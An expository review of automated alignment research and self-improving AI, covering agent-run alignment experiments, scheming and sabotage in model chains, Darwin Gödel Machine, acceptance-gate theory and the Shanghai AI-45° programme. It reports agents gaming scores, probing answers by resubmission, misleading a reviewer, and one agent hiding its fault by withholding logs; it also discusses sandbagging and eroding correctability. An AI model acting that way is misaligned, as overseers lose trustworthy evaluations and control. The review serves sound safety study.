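The best score is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60%, the best score is 80% and the trained model scores 75%, the gap recovered is 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

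Their methods did not always work elsewhere. The best one carried over to judging mathematics and code, but another failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a percentage point, which could have been chance.

The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. One trick was to change a single answer and resubmit the whole set to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On the coding task, agents were supposed to learn from the weak model's judgments, but they ran the programs to find out which ones worked. Wen and colleagues tried to close such loopholes, but the agents found new ones. The researchers therefore recommend testing every method on data that the agents have never had access to.

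In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) moved from this research puzzle to ten faults that matter in real models, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to train it out of a small model. A monitor read the code for each method and rejected any that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the small model's general ability.

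For all ten faults, the leading method improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced nearly all the faults in conversations staged by Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025. But when agents tried to improve their score on only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents, because only they could improve their methods after seeing the results. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. But an agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

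Another part of the same study is the closest test so far of one generation aligning the next. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model's alignment score to 65%. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

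This is an impressive result for so little data, and it shows that a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one, but not that the stronger model's goals were good. Sonnet 5 was optimizing the same kind of audit score that Chen and colleagues used to judge the outcome, on ten faults that people had already identified and learned to measure. Anthropic also notes that nobody checked whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a model in a real chain would go through.

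The agents in this study appear to have cheated less than those in the first, although the monitor may have missed some cases. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In 8, it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans.

It is less clear how much guidance the agents need. Wen and colleagues got much better results when they gave each agent a different direction to explore, while Chen and colleagues found that starting from human ideas made no difference. In both cases people had already chosen the problem and built the tests. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that had to create tests themselves. People were still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas, and the agents were poor at locating cheating in research. As a remedy, the paper proposes co-improvement, in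 which people and AI do research together. The Shanghai group mentioned earlier has also automated part of this work, with a search for better training recipes.

### A scientist without goals

The agents cheated because they were trying to get a high score. In February 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building an AI that does not try to achieve anything. Their Scientist AI would have two parts, one that comes up with theories to explain what it has observed and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would express their uncertainty as probabilities. A chatbot learns to produce the kind of text that people write or approve of, but a Scientist AI would treat a person's statement as something to explain. If an engineer wrote "the bridge is safe" in a report, it would conclude that the engineer wrote this and then consider how likely the claim is to be true.

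Bengio and colleagues suggest that Scientist AI could help human scientists and act as a guardrail for other AI systems, blocking any proposed action whose estimated probability of causing harm is too high. It could also help people work out whether and how to build more capable agents safely. In that role, it would be a trusted helper in developing its successors, but would have no stake in their goals.

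Under the Scientist AI proposal, safety should grow with capability because more computing power should bring the system closer to the probabilities that its evidence supports, making it both more useful and a better judge of danger. This works only if its training rewards accurate explanation and nothing else. Someone could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and then carrying out the answer. The design therefore removes the danger posed by the AI's own motives, but people remain responsible for the questions they ask and for what they build with the answers.

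### The case for small steps

All these plans become more plausible if the capability gap between helper and successor stays small. People might be unable to judge a system far more intelligent than they are, but a slightly less capable model could follow most of that system's reasoning, work at the same speed and run in thousands of copies. Developers could also give the successor more freedom gradually while the older model monitors it.

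People would not have to solve the whole problem before they start. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that they should aim for AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He uses Leike's term for this, an "alignment MVP", after the "minimum viable product" that a new company brings to market. If people can work out how to align a superintelligence, they can also align this more modest system, and it might find a way to align a superintelligence even if they could not.

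Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. They judge some work by a number, such as how often a model lies on a test. They judge other work as they do ordinary science, by running experiments and arguing about what the results mean. The third kind is conceptual work, such as deciding whether a whole plan for superintelligence makes sense, which experiments can't settle, at least not before people have to decide. Carlsmith is optimistic about automating the first two kinds because people have a good record of judging them. He is much less optimistic about conceptual work, where even experts disagree for decades.

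He hopes that automated experiments will teach people how to judge conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. They could also put deliberate errors into philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them.

Sceptics grant that a trustworthy AI would help greatly to align a slightly more capable one. They doubt that anyone will have that first trustworthy AI, because a learning system powerful enough to produce even a modest AI researcher may already be powerful enough to develop dangerous aims. Making the later steps small does not answer this objection.

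### Research that people cannot grade

Even with a harmless first model, small steps in capability don't make it easier to judge the evidence at each step. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a chain in which Agent *N* does the research needed to align Agent *N* + 1. Each step ends with an estimate of the probability that the next agent is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues an aim of its own. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the current agent isn't scheming and the research seems to succeed.

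Researchers can't test a powerful AI by putting it in a position to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it shows about the powerful one. People often get this wrong. An agent that learns from their judgements will pick up their blind spots, as in training for corrigibility, and it may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, it might save a test of scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested.

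Combining the evidence is also difficult, because tests can share flaws. Suppose that a trustworthy model always passes a certain kind of test and a scheming one passes half the time. Before testing, the chance that the model is scheming is 50%. If it passes ten independent tests, that chance falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets any model pass, it falls only to about 9%, even though every test was carried out correctly and reported honestly. Research by many copies of one model is especially likely to share flaws, because the copies had the same training.

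In most sciences, researchers correct such mistakes over time. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether, but they abandoned the idea because of experiments and a better theory. Alignment researchers may not get that chance if their mistake leads a company to release a dangerous AI.

Bowkis and colleagues add that if the next agent will do the next round of research, people must also be able to assess its work well enough to judge the agent that follows it. This will probably get harder as the research grows more complex.

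Iterated amplification was supposed to help by splitting a hard judgement into easy ones. Bowkis and colleagues reply that some of the pieces will still require judgement. Existing methods also have no good way to recombine the pieces when the doubts about them are connected, as with the ten tests. They don't claim the problem is hopeless, and they propose studying it with questions that experts can answer but other people can't.

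The 2026 experiments avoid most of these difficulties because the agents worked towards scores that people chose in advance. Chen and colleagues cite this as a reason to study such tasks first, and say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that early successes could make people complacent and lead them to hand over the harder work just when they can no longer catch errors.

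### How flaws pass down the chain

A model that helps train its successor may pass on its blind spots. If it doesn't classify a certain kind of misleading answer as dishonest, it won't train its successor to avoid such answers, and the successor won't flag them in the model after that. Each model might then approve the next without any intent to deceive, because neither can detect the flaw.

A scheming helper would be worse, because it could sabotage its research, or do poor work on purpose and let people think it could do no better. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that automated researchers can do this subtly. Carlsmith compares the problem to checking an employee's code. A reviewer who reliably catches honest mistakes may still miss a bug the employee has carefully hidden.

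Carlsmith sees three ways to get alignment research from AI despite the risk of scheming. The first models able to do expert alignment research may simply not be schemers, which he thinks is plausible if they resemble today's models. If they do scheme, people might detect it and train it away. As a last resort, people could try to get useful research out of a schemer, as OpenBrain does with its first model. Carlsmith finds this last option frightening and would use it only briefly, for work people can check thoroughly.

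Copying a model's behaviour doesn't always copy its flaws, though. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers training a weaker model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one that may be misaligned. This can reproduce most of the stronger model's ability cheaply. If the stronger model hides a bad motive but behaves well in every training example, the weaker one might learn the good behaviour without the motive. The imperfect imitation that Yudkowsky worries about would then be helpful, because it would remove the misalignment. Developers would still have to check that the misalignment was gone, and the examples might contain faults they hadn't noticed.

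### The same help for capability research

Automation could also speed up alignment and capability research equally, which would not help alignment research finish first. Suppose that alignment needs five more years of human research and that dangerously capable AI is three years away. If both kinds of research become ten times as fast, alignment will take six months and the dangerous AI will arrive in less than four months. To finish first, alignment research would need a speedup more than two-thirds greater than that of capability research.

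Carlsmith takes some comfort that alignment and capability research face many of the same obstacles. An agent that cheats on its experiments also hinders people who want a more capable model, so companies have a commercial reason to solve the problem. But capability researchers can usually measure what they want, and if a training run fails they can try again. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to fall behind for a similar reason. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took only half an hour of training, whereas some faults may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days.

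Some critics go further and say that efforts to automate alignment research will also speed up capability research. Carlsmith thinks this effect is small compared with that of companies' existing spending on capability. He is more worried about the alternative, in which AI does the capability research and a few slow humans do the alignment research. But he doesn't expect automation to create enough time by itself, and wants companies and governments to be able to hold capability back while alignment work catches up.

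## Can tests decide which changes to accept?

Developers who cannot follow how a model built its successor can still test the successor. Tests don't give the certainty of a proof, but they can settle questions that nobody has settled by proof. For example, a seemingly useful tool for running test programs may help a coding agent with one model or task and confuse it with another. Developers can't prove in advance which will happen, but they can run the agent with and without the tool and compare the results.

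### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the Gödel machine's aim of a program that rewrites itself, but replaced proof with test results. Their system improves coding agents, each of which consists of a language model and the code around it. The model never changes. The agents rewrite only the surrounding code, such as their tools and the steps they follow. The process works like this:

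1. An archive starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files.
2. The program picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent reads the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
4. The program tests this new agent on a few coding problems and, if it does well enough, on more.
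5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the program discards it.

The last step requires no improvement. Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep weaker agents because some lead to better ones later, and two of their best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of tasks from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had begun to try each problem several times and choose the best attempt. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed, so the later agents had become better at improving agents. The gains also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the process had never used. With that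 model, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%.

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect. They also set time limits, let agents change only their own code, and kept a record of every agent's ancestry. They found no harmful behaviour. The benchmarks measured only coding skill. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the self-improvement loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations.

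One of their own experiments shows how a test can go wrong. The language model sometimes pretended to have used a tool and made up the results, so they ran the process for 150 rounds, scoring agents on how well they avoided this fault. One agent reached the perfect score of 2 after only two changes, but the fault remained. Against its instructions, the agent had stopped recording the information that the scoring program needed to detect the fault. Another agent actually reduced the fault and scored 1.67. The scoring program was hidden from the agents, which made such gaming less common but did not prevent it, because the agents still controlled the records the program examined.

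### Luck and hidden losses

A test can also mislead without any gaming. A loop that tries 100 useless changes, each with a 5% chance of looking better by luck, can expect to accept five of them. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit this risk with an error budget for the whole process. If the budget is 5%, the gate may allow attempt *k* an error rate of

5% / (*k* × (*k* + 1)),

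which is 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. These rates add up to 5% over an endless run, so the chance of ever accepting a change that is no improvement is at most 5%. The attempts need not be independent. But the gate must fix the proposed change before it draws fresh test cases, and it must count failed attempts too.

In a simulation with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds, a quick check on eight test cases accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the runs. The stricter gate accepted none, but it needed about nine times as many test cases. A simpler gate that allowed each attempt a 5% error rate also accepted none, with fewer test cases than the stricter gate. In other simulations, the stricter gate made fewer errors than the simpler one, but nearly all the errors it avoided involved changes that made no difference, and it accepted fewer real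 improvements. The stricter gate's error budget matters more in long runs, because the simpler gate's 5% allowance for each attempt adds up without limit.

A shrinking error rate also makes later improvements harder to accept. With at most 512 test results for each attempt, Wu and colleagues calculate that one version of their gate would accept a certain small improvement 24% of the time at the first attempt, 4.6% at the tenth and 1% at the fortieth. They prove that if the evidence for each attempt can't exceed a fixed strength, the gate will accept only finitely many changes. Collecting more evidence for later attempts can avoid this, but the amount of testing required keeps growing.

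An overall gain can also hide losses on tasks that the system used to do well. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies changes to an agent's harness, which is the code, instructions and tools around a fixed model. Its gate, the test for accepting a change, compares the gain on tasks the agent fails with the largest loss it allows on the rest. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and the gate allows its success on the other 80% to shift by up to 5 percentage points. The worst possible loss is then 4 points overall, so a change must raise success on the failed tasks by more than 20 points to make up for it.

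Under this rule, the gate can approve no more changes once the agent fails fewer than about 4.8% of its tasks, because even fixing every failure could not outweigh the allowed loss. Cai and colleagues show that a gate that measures each change's actual losses can approve changes beyond that point, but it needs more tests to confirm each gain as the gains get smaller.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, built an agent around a similar error budget. Its gate can check the evidence at any time without raising the error rate. On 52 SWE-bench problems, the added machinery raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another.

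These guarantees apply only to the score the designers chose. If that score is an average over many tasks, a disaster that happens once in a million uses barely lowers it. A change that causes such a disaster might pass as an improvement, so a safety gate has to check for unsafe changes directly.

### Why a cautious gate may stop all progress

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks how much improvement such a gate can let through. Let δₙ be its false acceptance rate at step *n*, and let *t*ₙ be the share of safe changes that it accepts. In this setting, every safe change counts as a good one. Scrivens sets two conditions:

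- The sum of all the δₙ is finite, because even small risks add up over a long chain.
- The sum of all the *t*ₙ is infinite, because otherwise the gate would accept only finitely many good changes, and the system would eventually stop improving.

A gate can meet either condition alone, by rejecting everything or by accepting everything. Scrivens proves that a large class of tests cannot meet both, because the two rates are linked by

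*t* ≤ *C* × δ^β,

where *C* is a constant and β lies between 0 and 1. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that a test gives each change a result *x*. Let *r*(*x*) be the probability of that result for a safe change divided by its probability for an unsafe one. Then *t* is the average of *r*(*x*) over unsafe changes, counting only those that the gate accepts and putting zero for the rest.
2. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of products, gives for any α > 1:

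   *t* ≤ (average of *r*^α over unsafe changes)^(1/α) × δ^(1 − 1/α)

3. The first factor depends on how the results for safe and unsafe changes overlap, and not on where the gate draws the line. Call it *C*, and write β for 1 − 1/α.

If the false acceptance rate falls as *c*/*n*^*p*, with *p* greater than 1, its sum is finite, and the inequality limits *t*ₙ to at most a constant divided by *n*^(*p*β). If the average in the proof is finite for a large enough α, one can choose α so that *p*β is also greater than 1, which makes the sum of the *t*ₙ finite too.

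For example, suppose the results for safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart. The best gate accepts every change whose result is above some threshold. To limit the false acceptance rate to 1%, the gate needs a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average for unsafe changes. That is 1.33 above the average for safe changes, so only about 9% of them pass. If the limit is one in a million, only about 0.009% of safe changes pass.

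Suppose also that the false acceptance rates may add up to 1 over the whole run. It is best to spread this risk budget evenly:

| Number of steps | False acceptance rate at each step | Share of good changes accepted | Good changes accepted in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.2% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 18 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 33 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.055% | 55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.009% | 87 |

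Even if every proposed change is good, a million steps yield only about 87 accepted improvements. If half are bad, the total is about 44. A budget of 1 is also generous, since it permits an average of one unsafe acceptance if every proposal is bad. With the much safer rate of 1% divided by *n*², the inequality implies that an endless run would accept fewer than 0.5 good changes on average, so the system would most likely never improve.

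### A gate that checks the change itself

Scrivens's solution is a verifier that accepts a change only if it can show that the change is safe. For example, suppose a robot's controller has steered it past every obstacle in a list of scenarios, and the smallest distance it kept from any obstacle was *m*. Let *L* be an upper limit on how far the robot's path can shift when the controller's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, change by one unit. The verifier accepts any new controller whose parameters differ from the original ones by less than *m*/*L*.

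If *m* is 10 centimetres and *L* is 5 centimetres per unit, the verifier accepts changes of less than 2 units. These changes shift the path by less than 10 centimetres, so the robot still misses every obstacle. The false acceptance rate is zero for the listed scenarios, and the verifier can keep accepting a fixed share of the good changes. If it accepts half, a million steps could yield 500,000 accepted changes, while the test would yield 87.

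The theorem does not apply to this verifier, even though it also answers only yes or no, because the verifier has more information. The theorem covers a gate that uses a few features of each change, when safe and unsafe changes overlap across the whole range of those features. The verifier uses all the parameters, along with a known region around the original controller in which every change is safe. Scrivens concludes that safety gates should rely on verification instead of classification, but the theorem limits gates that have too little information, whether they are called classifiers or verifiers.

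All 500,000 changes also have to stay close to the original system, unless somebody verifies a new starting point. For a language model with about seven billion parameters, Scrivens calculates that the safe region has room for only about two ordinary training steps. So a system could make many tiny changes within that region without becoming much more capable.

Scrivens also tried the verifier on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. All 50 changes sampled inside the region were safe. The verifier would have rejected all 100 sampled outside it, although 92 of those were also safe. The guarantee depends on the value of *L*, which was an estimate with a safety factor of five. "Safe" meant only that the model could still predict text reasonably well. Verifying that a model will not deceive people would require a definition of deception and a limit on how much each change could affect it.

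### How much better would the tests have to be?

Scrivens lists several cases that the theorem does not cover. A gate can be perfect if safe and unsafe changes never give the same test result. The proof may fail if a system can choose only from a limited set of changes, or if designers restrict the system beforehand to changes they have verified. Some risk schedules, such as 1/(*n* × (ln *n*)²), fall outside the main theorem because they have a finite sum but shrink very slowly. With one of these, the best test might meet both conditions, though the limit of 87 would still hold for a million steps with the same budget.

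The limit of 87 depends heavily on the quality of the test. If the curves are two standard deviations apart instead of one, a million steps yield about 3,000 accepted improvements. At five standard deviations they yield about 600,000, more than the verifier yields in Scrivens's comparison. Developers could raise the separation from one standard deviation to five by combining 25 equally good tests, but only if the tests' errors were independent. Tests of AI systems often miss the same problems, as Bowkis and colleagues warned about research on scheming. Scrivens reports separations of only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations in three physical control systems. At 0.09, a million steps would yield fewer than two accepted improvements.

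The main theorem also assumes that the overlap between safe and unsafe changes stays the same. An extension lets it vary, but only within a fixed limit. The system can keep improving if the tests do too. If a gate keeps its false acceptance rate at 1% divided by *n*² at step *n* and still accepts half of all good changes, the separation between safe and unsafe changes must be 2.3 standard deviations at the first step, 4.8 at the hundredth and 7.7 at the millionth. Because this growth is slow, the theorem allows safety and capability to co-evolve, as long as each generation helps to build better tests.

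It would be hard to know that the tests had improved enough. To show with 95% confidence that a gate accepts fewer than one in a million unsafe changes, developers would need to test it on about three million changes known to be unsafe and have it reject them all. Scrivens estimates that if a gate learns from labelled examples and its error rate at step *n* must fall as 1/*n*², the number of examples it needs grows as *n*⁴. At the tenth step, it would need 10,000 times as many as at the first. A company that releases a few new models a year cannot collect this much evidence about whole models. Collecting it is more realistic for small, frequent code changes, where examples are easy to collect.

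### Changes that weaken later correction

A change could pass every test of present behaviour and still make the system harder to correct later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) describe a "utility-learning tension" in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. A self-improving system accepts changes that raise its utility, meaning its score on the evidence it has, but these changes may destroy the conditions it needs to learn from new evidence.

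Their example is a program that sorts points on a line into two groups, using the sign of a polynomial such as *x*² − 0.5. Each time a more complicated polynomial improves its score, the program raises the highest power of *x* it can use by one. With powers up to *x*¹⁹, it can match any labels for 20 different points, including random ones. A teacher who corrects 20 mistakes will then see all 20 disappear, but the program may have memorised the corrections without learning anything about the points in between.

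One paper proves that a self-modifying system keeps a general guarantee of being able to learn only if the complexity of everything it could turn itself into has a fixed limit. The paper therefore proposes accepting a change only if it improves results on separate test data by a set margin and keeps the system's complexity below a limit that depends on how much data is available.

The guarantee covers every possible pattern of data, including the worst. Large neural networks often learn well even though they could memorise a great deal, so a real system that exceeds the limit may still be learning. The theorem shows that good scores alone cannot prove that it is.

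Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, apply the idea to safety. They call a system teachable if it can still learn from corrections after it has modified itself. In one of their examples, a system learns from both task rewards and human corrections, but each time it edits its learning rule, it gives the corrections a little less weight. If each edit cut that weight by 10%, a correction would have only about an eighth of its original effect after 20 edits. The system may make these edits simply because corrections lower its score, without any aim of resisting people, and anyone who looked only at its work would see it improving.

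A system can stop learning from corrections without its goals changing, which makes this problem different from the incorrigible AI that Gillen and Harms worry about. It is also easier to test for. Before accepting a change, developers could give the old and new versions the same small set of corrections and compare how much each learns from them, including in situations the corrections didn't mention. Wang and colleagues recommend such tests and also suggest reserving part of a system's capacity for future corrections. Their evidence so far comes from theory and a small artificial experiment, in which a system's visible competence barely changed while corrections lost their effect.

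### Tests that go out of date

A test can stop working as the system changes, because the system may begin to fail in ways the test cannot detect. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews this problem in robots. While a robot arm mostly misses the object it reaches for, a sensor that detects whether the object has left the table is a useful test. Once the arm has improved, it may lift the object quickly but crush it, and the same sensor will report success.

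Some systems in the review learned inside a simulated world. Training there can keep raising the predicted reward after performance on the real robot has begun to fall, because the policy learns to exploit small errors in the simulation. Reusing the same hidden test cases causes a similar problem, because a system that passes many rounds of selection may have adapted to those particular cases. In one benchmark that Luo and colleagues cite, coding agents improved on tests they could consult but lost 19 to 41 points out of 100 when hidden tests changed the conditions.

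An update can also undermine a safeguard that it doesn't change. For example, an emergency brake may work only up to the speed at which engineers tested it, and a new controller may drive faster. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend recording the assumptions behind each safeguard and rechecking them after every update that might affect them. For judges, they suggest that developers keep the judge fixed during each update, then test it on fresh outcomes, revise it if the system's behaviour has shifted, and rejudge the old data with the new version. Some examples should stay the same throughout, so that a revised judge still detects earlier kinds of failure.

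An AI system can keep accepting changes that pass its tests without ever completing its main task. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) had coding agents improve a simulated kitchen robot for 123 rounds. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. The agents made changes that passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task. Almost all the accepted changes improved perception, because the robot usually failed at an early step and rarely reached the later ones. The robot also learned to exploit a crude test of whether it was close enough to an object, which accepted any position within a sphere, by stopping exactly on the sphere's surface.

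### What must stay out of the system's reach

An acceptance test can fail without anyone noticing, so something independent has to check it. *MedForge-RSI* (2026), on a self-improving detector of medical deepfakes, reports a five-character programming error in its acceptance test. The error made the old and new versions tie on every proposal, and the test accepted them all. This lowered the final accuracy by 17.5 percentage points. The main evaluation still gave correct scores because it used different code. The project's safeguards include a check that the acceptance test can reproduce most of the answers already known to be correct.

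An error in a gate can spread further if developers use the same judge for several purposes. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of judges for robots, points out that one judge may choose the training data, supply the reward, rank the results and decide whether the robot can act. A mistake in the judge then affects all four, and each seems to confirm the others.

The system should therefore have no power to change the following parts of its gate:

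- **The scoring program and the acceptance rule.** A system that can edit either one can approve itself.
- **The records that the scoring program examines.** The agent that cheated in the Darwin Gödel Machine did so by changing these, so they should come from outside the agent's own code.
- **The hidden test cases and the error budget.** A system that can see the cases can fit its answers to them. If it can restart the count of attempts, it can keep trying until a bad change passes by luck.
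- **The means of stopping the system and restoring an earlier version.** Otherwise people may discover a mistake and be unable to undo it.

Researchers who build such systems often protect similar parts from change. Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, the test data and the budget in a protected layer. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an agent that may rewrite its own harness, with all the safeguards in parts it cannot modify. Other researchers let the system change more. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This need not weaken the gate, as long as the system cannot approve the changes it proposes.

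A protected test still has to improve, or it will go out of date. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) allows edits to a system's local evaluator only when the evaluator's verdicts differ from those of a separate real-world evaluation, and it applies different rules to those edits than to others, so something outside the system decides when the test is wrong. In Wang's experiment, people did this work, and they repaired the testing software about twice for every change that the agents got accepted. If that ratio is typical, faster self-improvement would require more human work on the tests, unless developers trust another AI to do it.

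## Has the Shanghai programme made safety and capability rise together?

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has made the fullest attempt so far to build AI whose safety grows with its capability. Since December 2024 it has published a principle, a theory, a training loop and several models. The loop uses tests to decide which changes to accept, and another AI system helps design the changes.

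### A line at 45 degrees

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-45° Law*, drew a chart with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one. Their "law" is a rule that developers should keep AI on the diagonal, so that safety improves as fast as capability. They think AI has in practice moved far below the diagonal.

The area below the diagonal contains two kinds of boundary. A yellow line gives early warning that a system is approaching a dangerous level of capability. Systems need only basic tests until they cross this line, and stricter safeguards after that. Red lines mark catastrophic and irreversible outcomes. The programme started with five red lines, which Yang and colleagues took from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists: AI replicating or improving itself autonomously, power-seeking, help with developing weapons,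 cyberattacks, and deception.

In *R2AI*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) say the law allows short dips below the diagonal, and they warn that rising above it could needlessly hold back innovation.

The diagonal is hard to interpret because the angle of a line depends on the scales of the axes. If a model's capability and safety scores both rise from 60 to 70, the model moves at exactly 45 degrees. On an easier safety test, the same model's safety score might rise only from 95 to 97, and the line would be nearly flat. For the same reason, it means little that leading models score higher on capability than on safety in a chart that Sun and colleagues reproduce.

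Equal progress on safety and capability may also not be enough. If a model resists 90% of attacks and its successor resists 95%, the successor fails half as often. But if each failure can do ten times as much harm, the expected harm is five times as great.

### Training one model for both

In July 2025 the laboratory put the law into practice with SafeWork-R1, a model that reasons about text and images. It started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes four stages of training:

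1. The model learns to reason at length from worked examples, many of them written by stronger models.
2. It learns by reinforcement, which means that it tries to answer questions and gets rewards for good answers. At first the questions only train general ability. Later they cover safety and values as well.
3. It learns to reason more briefly. Models often wrote unsafe things in their reasoning even when the final answer was safe, so the laboratory wanted them to write less of it.
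4. It learns to search the web and to state how confident it is in its answers.

In the second stage, the laboratory taught the harder tasks before safety because it had noticed that models tend to lose their safety training when they later learn harder tasks.

Three other models, called verifiers, supplied many of the rewards. A safety verifier tells safe answers from unsafe ones and flags needless refusals. A value verifier judges whether an answer fits human values in more than 70 kinds of situation. A knowledge verifier rewards only answers that are correct and confident, so lucky guesses earn no reward.

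The scores, in per cent, changed as follows:

| | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four safety tests | 63.4 | 89.2 |
| Average of two tests of values | 49.9 | 64.9 |
| Average of five reasoning tests | 61.2 | 68.9 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 86.3 | 74.9 |

The model's safety and reasoning both improved, and it did not become safer just by refusing more. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, the share it answered acceptably rose from 91.2% to 99.2%. But its instruction-following score fell by 11.4 points, more than the average gain in reasoning, although *SafeWork-R1* calls this "no significant drop".

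This is good evidence that developers can raise safety and reasoning in the same training run, but weaker evidence that one helps the other, since the model trained separately for each. The first stage probably accounts for much of the gain in reasoning, because it taught the model a way of thinking that stronger models already used. The best sign of a real link is that, in the third stage, models that learned to reason briefly also did better on safety and values than models that did not.

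Some of the safety results depend on a safety verifier that was also used to train the model. By the verifier's scoring, the share of harmless replies in red-teaming over several turns of conversation rose from 60.6% to 90.2%. But a model trained to score well with a verifier may learn to give harmful replies that the verifier misses. This verifier was right 85.7% of the time on the laboratory's own test set, and when researchers read some of the conversations themselves, they found harmful replies from SafeWork-R1 that it had not marked as very harmful.

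The laboratory also claims that safety has become part of how the model thinks. To test this, researchers compared the model's internal activity at each word with safe reference answers. The match rose sharply at words such as "remember", "avoid" and "legal", and training made such words more common. This shows that the model had learned to think in terms of warnings, but not that it cares about what it is warning against.

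### An immune system for AI

Sun and colleagues set out the theory behind the programme two months later. They compare safety to immunity, which a body builds through exposure to new germs. In their approach, which they call "safe-by-coevolution", an AI should face new attacks throughout its lifetime and learn both to resist known threats and to recover from unknown ones.

Sun and colleagues use an inductive safety argument to claim that coevolution could work indefinitely. They count a system as safe if it lies within a "safety margin", the set of conditions that it must meet. The argument has two premises, both presented as hypotheses. The first is that the initial system lies within the margin, which they expect to achieve with existing methods such as formal verification and human oversight. The second is that, for any system within the margin, there is a process that produces a next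 system also within it. This second premise is too weak to support coevolution, because a process that never changes the system would satisfy it. The premise would also have to state that the process makes the system more capable. That is the disputed claim, and Sun and colleagues report no experiments that test it.

Sun and colleagues accept that a system will sometimes meet a danger its safeguards do not cover. If it crosses a red line, the developers halt it, redefine the safety margin, and use older, trusted versions of its parts to rebuild a system they can verify. The induction then restarts from that system. This "reset-and-recover" procedure is sensible, but it shows how little the induction had guaranteed, since all the earlier systems were safe by a definition that has turned out to be wrong. The procedure also works only if somebody notices the failure in time and can still stop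 the system. Sun and colleagues themselves point out that advanced AI, unlike living things, cannot be allowed a single irreversible failure.

The design has four parts:

- **A fast model** checks everything that enters and leaves the system. It catches familiar threats cheaply, and developers can update it within a short time.
- **A slow model** writes the answers. It is large, reasons about long-term consequences, and handles doubtful cases that the fast model passes on.
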